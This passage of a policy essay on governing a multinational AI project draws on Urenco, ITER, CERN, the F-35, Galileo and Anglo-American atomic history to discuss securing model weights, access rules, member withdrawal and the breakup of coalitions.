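Intelsat's rules also left out rockets, and that omission had larger consequences. When France and Germany built their own communications satellite, Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. This condition gave French officials a strong argument for funding the Ariane rocket. The United States, as lead partner, had encouraged its allies to build a competitor by restricting their access to launches.

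### Urenco and the theft of its designs

Urenco's founders had a more dangerous secret technology to protect, the gas centrifuge. It spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards, leaving the gas near the centre richer in uranium-235, the form used in reactors and bombs. Plants pass the gas through many centrifuges in turn. The same machines can make fuel for a power station or, with further passes, material for a bomb.

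West Germany, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands agreed in 1969 that each would build its own pilot plant, according to WISE International, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. They signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970. Urenco says a Joint Committee of the three governments supervises the partnership and considers changes of ownership and transfers of technology, but the committee could not watch everyone who worked with the designs.

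In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam laboratory that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. Two years later his managers sent him to the Almelo plant for about two weeks to help translate secret German designs. A colleague saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and reported him. The laboratory moved Khan to less sensitive work in October 1975, and that December he left for Pakistan with designs and the names of parts suppliers. Pakistan used this information to enrich uranium for the bombs it tested in 1998, and Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted Khan of attempted espionage in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly.

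The partnership increased the danger because it gave people in one country a reason to handle and translate another country's secrets, although a purely national programme could have hired the same careless subcontractor. Pakistan needed several years, and many parts bought abroad, to turn the drawings into enriched uranium, but someone who stole model weights and already had enough chips could be running the model within days.

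### Machines that the operator cannot open

Urenco and its governments later separated control of the centrifuge technology from the operation of the plants. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) describes how the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which Urenco owns equally with a French nuclear company now called Orano, controls the classified know-how for designing and making the centrifuges. ETC supplies centrifuges to French and American plants as "black boxes", meaning that the operators feed in gas and collect the product but may not open the centrifuges or learn how to make them.

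This lets two more countries have modern plants while few extra people learn the secrets. But the operators depend on ETC for repairs and new machines. Sealing a centrifuge also does not stop its operator from enriching uranium for a bomb, so governments still need inspectors and rules on use. A hosted AI model would need them too, because a member could misuse it without seeing the weights.

The rules on using Urenco's technology have a large gap. In June 2026 the British government asked the company to help it resume making fuel for military reactors, such as those in British submarines, which run on weapons-grade uranium. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the Almelo treaty bars the joint plants from making uranium for bombs and limits military use by members without nuclear weapons.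 But it bans only commercial use of the centrifuges outside the partnership, so Britain could build a military plant of its own.

The governments' committee has no explicit power to refuse Britain the machines. Germany, the Netherlands or France could try to block the supply through their representatives at ETC, but the Dutch government has told its parliament that Urenco must cooperate because Britain reserved this right when the company was founded. The German government has less direct influence because the energy companies RWE and E.On hold the German third of Urenco. The government is reportedly willing to pay €4 billion for that stake (Nieuws.nl, *Duitsland wil belang in uraniumverrijker Urenco kopen*, 2026).

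Most members of an AI project would have armed forces that wanted to use the model, and a vague clause on peaceful use would postpone the argument over military use until the model was finished. Military uses range from translating documents to designing weapons, so the founders should name the ones they allow and decide who rules on the rest.

### Who should hold the weights

An AI project can publish its model's weights, give each member a copy, or host the model centrally and let members use it over a network. Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice to the founders, though they assume for illustration that members will license the models. A project could also give members sealed copies, which they can run but not read.

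| Access rule | What a member loses if relations sour | What an outsider gains from one leak |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Only future models | Nothing, because it already has the weights |
| A copy for each member | Updates and future models | The whole model, for good |
| A sealed copy for each member | Updates, and the model itself once its keys expire | Little from the encrypted file; the whole model if the thief also gets the keys |
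| Central hosting | The service, at once | The whole model from stolen weights; temporary use from a stolen password |

Published weights suit a country whose main fear is a foreign supplier cutting it off, because nobody can take them back. But the project cannot withdraw the model if testers discover a month after release that it can help someone make a biological weapon, and anyone with modest skill can train away its refusals. Non-members also get the model without paying, so some governments may prefer not to join.

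Separate copies give members almost the same independence, but every copy is another target. If a thief has a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from any one site, and the risks are independent, the chance of a theft over five years is about 10% with one site and 51% with seven. In reality, some sites would be much less secure than others, and the thief could target the weakest. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that private developers may be unable to protect weights from a state determined to steal them without their own government's help. A small member may not have a security service that can provide that help.

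Central hosting leaves fewer copies to guard, and a data centre can limit how fast data leaves the building. At 10 megabits a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than nine days. The same connection could carry about 300,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, enough for 10,000 people reading answers at once. Serving ten million people at once would require a connection a thousand times faster, but someone could then copy out the model in under fifteen minutes. The limit therefore protects a model with few users much better than one that serves whole countries. It also would not stop an employee from carrying the model out on a disk.

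A member that relies on central hosting has to trust whoever controls the data centre. The host could cut it off during a dispute, or read the questions that its ministries send. Two sites in different countries, each able to serve everyone, would reduce the risk of a cutoff. On the same assumptions, the second copy would raise the five-year risk of theft from 10% to 18%. I think the added risk is worth accepting for members that joined to escape dependence on a single foreign supplier. Another safeguard is to split the weights so that no member can run the model alone.

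Sealed copies come closest to Urenco's black boxes. Some AI chips can already keep a model encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. A member could then run the model in its own data centre and keep its questions private without seeing the weights, while the project held the keys. But in 2025 university researchers defeated such protections on Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a member would have.

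The project could also host its newest model and give members copies of older ones. The length of the delay matters. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that openly released models are more than six months behind the best closed ones, though only three months behind in some abilities, so a year-old copy may be no better than a model anyone can download. Its theft would do little harm, but it would also give members little protection if they lost access to the newest model. A copy two or three months old would be more useful to members, but thieves would also have more reason to steal it.

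Members need not all have the same rights. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest full technological access for a few founders and more limited access for countries that join later. This would mean fewer copies of the technology, but later members would be more like customers than partners, and their contributions should reflect that.

### Open science or secrecy

The proposals differ on openness because their supporters want the projects to do different things. EFAI's founders want an open laboratory, while MacAskill's plan for an AGI monopoly depends on keeping weights and methods from rivals.

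Openness helps a research laboratory attract scientists who could earn more at a company but want to publish. It also lets European start-ups use discoveries that taxpayers paid for, and lets outsiders find mistakes. The genome project deliberately used openness to put pressure on its laboratories, since its daily release rule showed everyone which ones had fallen behind. An American official who supported the rule called it "punishment by public humiliation". Because everyone has the results, openness also makes it harder for one government to take control of them.

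Supporters of secrecy fear that MacAskill's project would lose the lead that would give it time for safety checks. A rival that stole the weights would catch up immediately, and one that learned a much cheaper training method might need only a few months. Hastings-Woodhouse, who considers a project run by the United States alone, recommends that it prepare for the theft of its weights as it would for a threat of military action.

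Secrecy also removes outside critics, so the project needs its own. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for staff to raise safety objections, with a representative who can speak for them so they stay anonymous. She would also give a board of technical experts legal power to refuse new training runs. A joint project would need to protect staff who object from their own governments as well as their managers.

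The disagreement is smaller while the open laboratory is far behind the frontier. With about 1% of America's compute, EFAI is unlikely to train a model whose weights would be unusually dangerous, so it would mostly lose commercial advantage by publishing. A much cheaper way to train models would be the exception. EFAI could publish safety tests and ways of inspecting models immediately, and withhold more efficient methods for a fixed period while European companies used them.

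Germany's experience with genome research suggests that such head starts may achieve little. Its research ministry arranged months of privileged access for industry but could not trace a single patent to it. A few months may be more useful in AI, where a firm can put a new method into a product without waiting for a patent. Still, the founders should check whether anyone has used the head start before they renew it.

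### Who owns the know-how

A patent gives its owner about twenty years of exclusive use in return for publishing the invention. A trade secret has no fixed term, but the law protects it only while it stays secret and its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it. Anyone who discovers the same thing independently may use it. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership's agreement to cover the secrets members develop together as well as the patents. They note that leading AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets to avoid revealing crucial technical information.

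Joint ownership is more fragile for a secret than for a patent, because one careless member can lose the secret for everyone, while the owners keep a patent even if one of them is careless with the documents. The agreement should therefore set minimum security rules for anyone who receives a secret, and make members pay for losses they cause by breaking those rules. Payment would not restore the secret, but the risk of having to pay would give finance ministries a reason to fund security.

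Companies that join will bring their own secrets. Intelsat's terms are a reasonable starting point, since contractors kept the technology they already had and members shared what they had paid for. Intelsat also limited where members could use the results, which would be much harder to enforce in AI. An engineer can recognise a patented part in another company's satellite, but an inspector could hardly tell whether a company had reused the project's data mixture in its own model. If the project hires a leading AI company, it should either require the company to keep its project team separate from its other teams, or pay it less on the assumption that it will reuse what it learns.

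The project could put its joint secrets into a single company, as Urenco did with ETC. A later treaty published by the UK government records that Urenco's centrifuge technology is licensed to ETC and that both Urenco and its French partner may use it. A single company can track who has seen which documents and can go to court without asking seven governments. But its shareholders could obstruct a use that the project's treaty allows, so that treaty should state when they must grant a licence.

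People will take much of the know-how with them when they leave. Researchers on loan from national laboratories will go home, and others will join competitors. California, where many AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid this. Trying to stop people from using their general experience would drive away the best candidates. The project has more control over code, data and documents, and it can let only a few people see the complete training recipe. Khan could have taken home what he remembered anyway, but he also took drawings and a list of suppliers, which his employers could have kept from him.

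## Preparing for a member that leaves, is expelled or changes its plans

A government that leaves a joint project takes knowledge with it, and may also take a fifth of the budget or the only factory that makes a certain part. Founders seldom want to discuss withdrawal while they are persuading one another to join, but its terms are much harder to agree on once one side has a grievance.

### How often members leave

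Countries rarely withdraw from international organisations. For *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) searched news archives and official records for exits from 534 organisations, each with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. They found 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, of which 387 were withdrawals by the member and 101 were suspensions by the organisation. That is three or four withdrawals a year worldwide, and the number has not been rising. In Good Authority, a political science website, they add that withdrawals occurred in only 2% of country-years, so in a typical year about one country in fifty left at least one organisation.

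These figures are a poor guide to a joint AI project. Many of the organisations cost a member little, while an AI project might cost it billions every year. The count also leaves out projects without a treaty organisation, so it misses Turkey's removal from the F-35. Small risks also add up across members and years. If each of seven members had a 1% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the project would have about an even chance of losing at least one within ten years.

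Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a way to bargain. By some calculations, governments carry out about 10% of their threats to leave. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would quit CERN, and the chancellor reversed the decision within two weeks. About half of the countries that leave come back, as Spain did to CERN. The other members should therefore keep negotiating during the notice period, and a treaty should set terms for return as well as departure.

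Countries are more likely to leave when they want different policies from the other members, or when they are losing power and expect a worse bargain later. One country's departure rarely prompts others, but a powerful country's departure can. Britain left the UN's industrial development agency in 2012, and eight more states had followed by 2017. Losing a founding member also raises the risk that an organisation will collapse, and nearly every member of a young AI project would be a founder.

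In January 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to leave 66 international bodies, listed in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). Several deal with science or technology, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the International Renewable Energy Agency, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which funds civilian work by former weapons scientists. None of these builds or runs a large shared machine. ITER is not on the list, and neither is CERN, where the United States is only an observer.

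Only six of the 66 are formal intergovernmental organisations by Good Authority's definition. Leaving six would still be a sharp break with the past, because the United States had previously left 18 such organisations in total and never more than two in a year. More organisations could be added to the order, since the president was still reviewing the State Department's findings.

### How ITER coped without the United States

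The United States left ITER in 1998, while the partners were still designing the reactor, over concerns about its cost and management (American Institute of Physics, *Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER*, 2003). The projected cost had passed $8 billion by then, according to another report from the institute. The broadcaster VOA put it at $10 billion and reported that Congress had ordered the withdrawal.

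After the United States withdrew, Europe, Japan and Russia designed a smaller reactor for about half the price rather than trying to replace the American money. Its planned fusion output was 500 megawatts instead of 1,500. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, described the change in technical aims as slight. The lower price made the project attractive to the United States again, and it rejoined the talks in January 2003. China had also recently joined.

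The partners coped well because they had built nothing yet and could still change the whole design. An AI project could make similar changes every time it planned a new model. If it lost a member that contributed only cash, it could train a smaller model next time. It would have much more trouble if it lost the member that supplied its chips or housed its computers.

The United States was also not bound by a construction treaty when it left the project in 1998. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) made leaving harder. Members could not give notice during the first ten years, and the host, Euratom, can never do so. A member that leaves still owes its share of the construction cost.

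### Russia at CERN and ITER

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN and ITER both faced demands to exclude it, but their agreements allowed very different responses. Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and its scientists took part under a renewable five-year cooperation agreement. CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022 and decided that June not to renew the agreement, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. When the agreement expired in November 2024, several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their access.

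CERN therefore did not have to expel anyone, and the experiments had more than two years to hand the Russian teams' work to others. Russian institutes had paid about 4.5% of the experiments' combined budget, a share the other participants could cover. CERN also kept a separate agreement with an international laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, so the break was incomplete.

Russia is one of the seven parties to the ITER treaty, which has no expulsion clause. Jan Panek, an EU official, confirmed this to Science Business soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and a White House spokesperson said the same in a report by Ambrose. Amendments need every party's approval, so the other six could not add such a clause without Russia. Ending the treaty early would also require Russia's agreement.

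ITER also needed parts from Russia, a key supplier of the superconducting material for the reactor's magnets. Russia was also making a ring-shaped magnet for the top of the machine, due that spring. EU sanctions had long included an exemption for the project, according to Science Business' *ITER faces further delays if key parts stuck in Russia*. The magnet, which was nine metres wide and weighed 200 tonnes, left Saint Petersburg on 1 November 2022 (*Despite conflict Russia sends France giant magnet for nuclear fusion project*). EU auditors still warned that Russia's role might cause further delays and costs, Science Business reported. Russia's science minister toured the site as a member's representative in July 2026 (ITER's *Member visit* (2026)).

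The treaty and the parts Russia supplied both favoured keeping Russia in the project, so nobody can tell which mattered more. The founders of a new project can influence both. When only one member supplies a part, the others have a reason to keep that member even if they would like to remove it, and the member has a reason to feel safe from expulsion. In an AI project, the equivalent would be a member with the only data centre large enough for the main training run.

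A member that stays in a project also keeps its veto. Britain took part in ITER through the EU's nuclear research programme, lost its place after Brexit and chose not to pay to rejoin. It later considered associate status, which every ITER member, including Russia, would have to approve (Science Business, *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation*).

### Two German laboratories with a Russian shareholder

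Russia was the second-largest funder of two research machines in Germany. It paid about 27% of the construction cost of European XFEL (roughly €340 million of €1.25 billion in 2005 prices), while Germany paid 58%. It had promised about 17% (€178 million in the same prices) for FAIR, the ion accelerator in Darmstadt, and Germany had promised about 70%.

XFEL opened in 2017, so Russia had already paid for its part of the machine when it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and could not take that contribution back. After the invasion, XFEL suspended its agreements with Russian institutions and ruled out new ones, according to Science Business. That cut research ties, but the laser kept running. If a shareholder of a finished laboratory stops paying, the others have to cover its share of the running costs.

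FAIR was still under construction and was affected more. A Russian institute in Novosibirsk was supposed to build the collector ring, which gathers antiprotons for experiments. FAIR's council decided to finish the accelerator in stages and postponed the antiproton experiments. Germany added about half a billion euros in 2023, but the pandemic and rising building costs account for part of that sum, so it doesn't measure the cost of Russia's absence.

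Both laboratories are limited companies, and suspending cooperation with a shareholder doesn't cancel its shares. A joint AI company should therefore give the other owners the right to buy out a shareholder under government sanctions, at a price set by a formula. It should also suspend that shareholder's voting rights until the sale is complete.

### Turkey and the F-35

The American government removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019 because Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the system's radars would collect data on how to detect the aircraft. Turkey had joined as a third-tier partner, planned to buy about 100 aircraft and had already paid more than a billion dollars.

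Turkish firms made more than 900 parts for the F-35. The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million moving the work to other suppliers, far more than Turkey had contributed to the aircraft's development. Turkey stood to lose over $9 billion of work during the life of the programme. The move took longer than planned, and Turkish firms kept delivering parts under existing contracts until 2022 because cutting them off at once would have slowed production for everyone.

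The partnership rested on a memorandum, which made it simple to remove Turkey. The other partners signed a new version without Turkey, and in 2021 the United States formally told Turkey that the old one no longer applied. Turkey never received the six aircraft built for it, and the US Air Force later bought some of the aircraft Turkey had ordered. The case is relevant to small partners in an AI project because the memorandum gave Turkey so little protection. Turkey had money, contracts and a place in the programme, but the lead partner controlled the finished product.

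Removal was also possible because other firms could make the parts. American companies already knew how to build most of them, and the programme could pay for new tools. The same method would not have worked if the member had been the only supplier of a magnet.

### Britain and Galileo

Britain lost access to one service of Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, although nobody removed it from the project. Anyone can use Galileo's ordinary signal, but the service Britain lost, the encrypted Public Regulated Service, is reserved for governments and armed forces. Britain estimated that it had paid £1.2 billion towards Galileo, and a company in Surrey had built the navigation equipment for many of the satellites.

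EU rules, which Britain had helped write as a member, barred non-EU countries from working on the security technology of Galileo's encrypted service. After the Brexit vote, the Commission applied these rules to British firms and moved a backup security centre from southern England to Spain. Britain could have asked for access to the encrypted signal as a non-member, but it refused to rely on a system whose security it could not inspect. In 2018 it budgeted £92 million to plan its own satellites, which would have cost an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion, but it dropped the idea in 2020.

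Britain's payments had bought it membership rights, which it lost when it left the EU, a different and larger organisation. EFAI's founders plan to use an EU legal form, so their agreement should specify what happens to computing time and research results if a participant leaves the EU. A country that has helped pay for a model should also know whether it can use the model permanently or only while it remains a member.

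### The Lunar Gateway and a lead partner that changes its mind

A partner can also lose what it was promised even if no member leaves the project. Europe, Canada and Japan had agreed to help NASA build the Gateway, a small space station that was to orbit the Moon. In March 2026 NASA confirmed that it would stop developing the Gateway and build a base on the Moon's surface instead, according to The Space Review (2026). DW (2026) reported that American contractors had already built much of the station.

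The partners were also building parts of the station. A European living module with Japanese life support was in production in Turin, and a Canadian firm was developing a robotic arm. A commentary in The Space Review argued that the cancellation showed how insecure a junior partner's position is. ESA had secured three astronaut flights to the Gateway in return for its work, and its head, Josef Aschbacher, had to ask NASA how his astronauts could use those seats on the surface missions instead (The Standard's *Europe to negotiate with NASA on lunar missions*).

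In June, ESA decided to finish the detailed design of the living module and then see whether it could serve another purpose, while slowing work on a refuelling module. It also considered using the station's communications system in a planned European satellite network around the Moon (European Spaceflight's *ESA Details Next Steps for Agency’s Gateway Contributions*).

By December 2026, most of the partners had begun to find new roles, on different terms. In November, Canada was still weighing the future of Canadarm3, its $1.68 billion stake (Boucher, 2026, *NASA updates Moon Base CLPS program as Canada weighs Canadarm3’s future*). A month later, the arm had a role in building the Moon base (Nichols, 2026, *MDA Space’s Canadarm3 will help build moon base*). ESA planned to ask its members on 15 December to redirect €260 million that American decisions had freed, partly towards a European way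 of carrying crews into space (Parsonson, 2026, *ESA to Redirect €260M From Existing Programmes to Fund New Exploration Projects*).

Italy, an ESA member, made its own deal with NASA. It committed $5 billion to a habitat for the base and expects to send two astronauts to the Moon (Parsonson 2026, *Italy to Spend Over $5 Billion to Send Two Astronauts*). NASA signed the agreement on 8 December and called it the first major partnership since it announced the base (NASA 2026). A lead partner that changes its plans can thus bargain with the others one at a time. Comsat wanted to do this in 1964, but the Europeans refused to allow it.

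An AI project needs a separate rule for changes of plan, because withdrawal clauses don't apply when the member stays in the project. If Japan built a data centre for the project and the lead partner then switched to chips that could not work with it, the agreement could require the lead partner to find another use for the data centre or pay for its remaining value. It could also guarantee that Japan keeps the model access it was promised. The lead partner could still change course, but it would bear some of the cost.

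### What the treaties require

The table compares the terms of six agreements. They differ most in what happens to property.

| Agreement | When a member may leave | What it still owes | What happens to the assets | Can the others expel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN Convention | After the first seven years; takes effect at the end of the following financial year | Contributions until it leaves | CERN keeps them; the Convention provides no refund | Yes, by two thirds of all members, for failing to meet its obligations |
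| ITER agreement | After the first ten years, but never the host; takes effect at the end of the following financial year | Its full share of construction, and of decommissioning if it leaves during operation | ITER keeps them, and France takes over the site at the end | No |
| ESA Convention | After the first six years; takes effect at the end of the following financial year | Its share of commitments already approved, and compensation for ESA property on its territory that ESA can no longer use | ESA keeps its property; the leaver keeps rights it has already acquired | Yes, by two thirds of all members, for failing to meet its obligations |
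| Space station agreement, 1998 | On at least one year's notice | Terms to be negotiated before it leaves | Each partner owns what it supplied, with a special rule for Canada | No |
| Intelsat's permanent agreement, 1971 | On three months' notice | Capital for contracts approved before its notice | Intelsat keeps the satellites and pays out the leaver's share of their value | Yes, for failing to meet its obligations |
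| F-35 production memorandum, 2006 | On 90 days' notice | The cost of changing or ending contracts because it left, up to a cap | The leaver keeps information already received, within the agreed limits on use | The others replaced the memorandum to remove Turkey |

Under the CERN, ITER and ESA rules, the notice period can last from one year to almost two. An ITER member that gave notice in December 2026 would leave at the end of 2027, while one that waited until January 2027 would stay until the end of 2028. Two years is a short time in the life of a reactor, but an AI developer might release several models in that time.

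The special rule for Canada covers a member whose contribution is essential to the others. Canada supplied the space station's robotic arm. If Canada leaves, it must ensure that the United States can keep using the arm, and must hand over drawings, software, spare parts and test equipment on request. If the United States takes over the hardware, it owes Canada adequate compensation. An AI project could apply the same rule to a member that runs an essential data centre or wrote the software that keeps training runs going.

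Enforcement is weaker than the table suggests. If a former ITER member refused to pay its share of construction costs, the treaty would provide for consultation and mediation, but arbitration only if both sides agreed. The deposit of six months' contributions suggested earlier would be more dependable, because the project would already have the money.

### How large a hole a departure leaves

If a member that pays 20% of the budget leaves, the others can cut the programme by a fifth or each pay 25% more. In general, if the leaver's share is *s*, the others' payments must rise by *s*/(1 − *s*) to fill the gap.

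The last column below shows how many months of delay the smaller budget would cause if the others accept the cut and the cost of leading training runs grows 2.4-fold a year, the rate that Abecassis and colleagues use in their projections.

| Leaver's share of the budget | Rise in the others' payments | Or cut in the programme | Extra months behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | Less than 1 |
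| 9.1%, as for a non-host member of ITER | 10% | 9.1% | 1.3 |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | 3 |
| 27%, as for Russia in building XFEL | 37% | 27% | 4.3 |
| 52%, the American stake in MacAskill's plan | 108% | 52% | 10 |

A member's departure can do more harm than a three-month delay, because few projects can cut everything equally. Suppose the earlier project, with its budget of €10 billion a year, is bound by contract to spend €6 billion of that on computing. If a member with a 20% share leaves, the project has to take the lost €2 billion from the €4 billion that pays for researchers, data and testing, which halves the money for that work.

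A treaty that automatically passes a departing member's costs on to the others could turn one departure into several. If five members share a €10 billion programme equally, the first departure raises each remaining member's bill from €2 billion to €2.5 billion. If a second member leaves because of that increase, the last three owe €3.33 billion each, two thirds more than they agreed to. The founders would do better to shrink the programme by default when a member leaves, and to require each member's consent before its bill rises.

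They can also soften the cut by making a departing member pay its share of contracts signed before it gave notice, as ESA does. On a computing contract with two years left at €6 billion a year, a member with a 20% share would owe €2.4 billion. The project would then have time to reduce its other spending gradually. Finance ministries will dislike owing that much, so they may insist on shorter computing contracts, which usually cost more per hour.

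### Terms for leaving an AI project

None of the six agreements covered a product that a departing member could copy in an afternoon. If members hold readable copies of the weights, a promise to delete them is almost worthless, because no inspector can prove that a government has kept no copy. The agreement should therefore let a member that leaves in good standing keep the models it helped pay for, under the same use limits and security duties as before, but receive no later ones. If the founders cannot accept that outcome, they should use central hosting or sealed copies with expiring keys from the start.

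With a notice period, a member that plans to leave may be tempted to wait for a new model, copy it and then announce its departure. The project could stop sending new weights on the day it receives notice, but continue to offer the newest model over a network until the period covered by the member's last payment ends. Departures could also take effect only at the end of a two-year programme, so that no member leaves halfway through a training run. ITER's ten-year ban on leaving would be hard to justify in a field that changes so quickly, and might persuade cautious governments not to join.

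Expulsion needs a faster procedure. If a member has leaked weights or used the model for something the founders banned, the director-general should be able to suspend its access within hours, subject to a vote within a few weeks. The accused member should not vote, and a lead partner should not be able to decide the outcome alone. Otherwise it could expel any other member, as the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme. A member that misses a payment should be treated more leniently, since its budget may simply be late.

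The project can keep its staff more easily when a member leaves if it employs them directly. Researchers on loan from a national laboratory would have to go home when their government left, perhaps in the middle of a training run. Researchers employed by the project could stay, though it would have to decide whether they could still access the model weights. Good Authority notes that some organisations have debated whether to keep employing a former member's citizens. An AI project should settle this before any member leaves, and have its own vetting office assess each person individually. If it dismissed all of a former member's citizens, it could lose people it cannot replace, and they would take their knowledge home with them.

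Data centres are hardest to deal with when the departing member hosts them. ITER forbids its host to leave, but no treaty can physically stop a government from closing a site or taking control of it. The project should be able to move its main work elsewhere, which requires a second site and encryption keys held outside the host's territory. A host should give at least two years' notice and keep the site running throughout, because one year would be too short for the project to build a replacement. The EU, for example, is allowing about two years between the call for bids and the opening of its gigafactories. If the host wants to keep the computers, it could buy them at their remaining value.

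The project may need a licence from Washington to move its computers from a departing member to another country, even if the United States has never been a member, because American export rules can apply to advanced chips after their sale. If the United States left, the chips already in Europe or Asia would go on working, but Washington could refuse licences for replacements. A promise in the treaty might not prevent this. ITER's members agreed that nothing in their treaty would oblige them to transfer technology contrary to their own export laws, and an American government would probably demand the same exception. The founders should ask for licences that cover every planned site from the start and remain valid through any notice period. They should also buy spare chips, because some will fail in any large cluster and a licence to replace them can take months.

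## Preparing for the end of the coalition

Licences and spare chips can keep an AI project running after one member leaves. They help much less if the whole alliance breaks up, or if the strongest partner gets what it wanted and no longer needs the others. Soon after the first atomic bombs fell, the United States had what it wanted and no longer needed Britain.

### How often international organisations die

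*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) found that of 561 international organisations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Political scientists have tended to assume that such organisations almost never disappear. The 218 lasted 23 years on average, but this figure excludes the survivors, so it is not the life expectancy of a new organisation.

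Organisations are most at risk in their early years. Forty-seven, or about one in twelve of the full sample, ceased to exist within ten years of their founding, and about a fifth did so within twenty.

Many of these endings were reorganisations. Governments replaced 61 of the organisations with a successor and merged another 40 into other bodies, as they did with ELDO. They dissolved 58 outright and let 48 lapse through inactivity. Only four ended because their founding treaties expired, since founders rarely set an end date.

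Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also estimated that organisations with many members, a worldwide reach, or a technical or scientific task had a lower risk of dying. Each additional member was associated with a risk about 3% lower. Security organisations had a higher risk than others, but the difference is statistically significant only if replaced and merged organisations count as survivors. European organisations were about seven times as likely to die as global ones, but much of that gap disappears when survivors are counted that way, and the rest could be chance. Europeans therefore seem to have often reorganised their joint bodies without giving up on the work.

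The First World War shows the pattern on a small scale. Of the 47 organisations that existed in 1914, 16 ended during the war or in the decade after it. The 16 had seven members on average, half the average for the survivors. Both security organisations ended, but only two of the 19 technical ones did.

These are correlations, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni warns that successful organisations may attract members, so a large membership could be a result of success rather than a cause. She also concludes that organisations open to all states survive better, but in her regression, which holds region and size constant, those with restricted membership have the lower risk of ending.

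Based on these findings, the technical task in MacAskill's plan for an AI project favours survival, but its small membership and great military importance do not. A small founding group makes agreement faster but may make the project more fragile later. Money and prominence could help, since *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 major organisations that have died since 1815.

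Another study, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, finds that an organization is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leave. However, the departure of a region's dominant power is associated with survival, and many such powers later return, often after reforms. This offers limited reassurance for AI, because a project that lost the member with half its computers could keep its secretariat and treaty, and so count as a survivor, without ever training a competitive model again.

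The main data also exclude bodies with fewer than three member states or no permanent secretariat, so they leave out the British-American atomic project and the International Space Station, two of the most useful cases for a founder who fears a dominant partner.

### Atomic cooperation after the bomb

In 1941 Britain became the first country to decide to build an atomic bomb. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British showed little interest because they thought they were ahead. Within a year the American programme had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. The British minister in charge warned Churchill that the country's early research was "a dwindling asset" (quoted in Brown, *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*).

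Britain therefore had less to offer when Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same problem would exchange information freely, but sharing information about large plants would require separate arrangements. The Americans would bear most of the burden of production to avoid duplication in wartime. In return, Churchill let the president decide what share of any later commercial benefits Britain would get.

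In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides chose to end it. Brown writes that Roosevelt told nobody in his government about the agreement. He died the following April, and the American copy of the agreement then went missing. When the British sent a photocopy, American officials including Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, questioned whether it was genuine, according to UK Defence Journal.

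President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a new memorandum in November 1945 that called for "full and effective cooperation". The British took this to include help with a reactor for making plutonium, one of the two bomb materials. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, records the dispute that followed. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, argued that Britain was entitled to the information because it had given up its own work during the war. Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed.

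Congress settled the argument with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. Early drafts had allowed some international exchange, but news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened those who wanted secrecy. A section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information", and the final law allowed the death penalty for passing on restricted data, civilian as well as military. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) held out the prospect of sharing industrial knowledge once there were enforceable international safeguards against destructive use, but none existed. The administration still had to disclose the Quebec Agreement to the new congressional committee on atomic energy in 1947.

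Uranium was Britain's last strong source of leverage. Since July 1946 Britain and the United States had split new ore equally, and Britain was storing far more than it could use while American plants ran short. This led the United States to return to negotiations in November 1947. Under the deal of January 1948, the United States got most of the ore, and the Quebec Agreement lapsed, ending Britain's right to veto use of the bomb. In return, Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas, which the Americans interpreted narrowly. In WGBH's recording *McMahon Act and the Sharing of Nuclear Information*, a participant recalled that collaboration had continued mainly where it interested the Americans, such as in raw materials and intelligence.

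Britain had traded its ore for another promise and could not use that ore to bargain again. It had secretly begun its own bomb programme in January 1947 and tested a weapon in October 1952. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme, had meanwhile confessed to spying for the Soviet Union, which ended any chance of an early reconciliation. The Eisenhower administration did not want a full partnership again until 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and Americans suddenly felt vulnerable.

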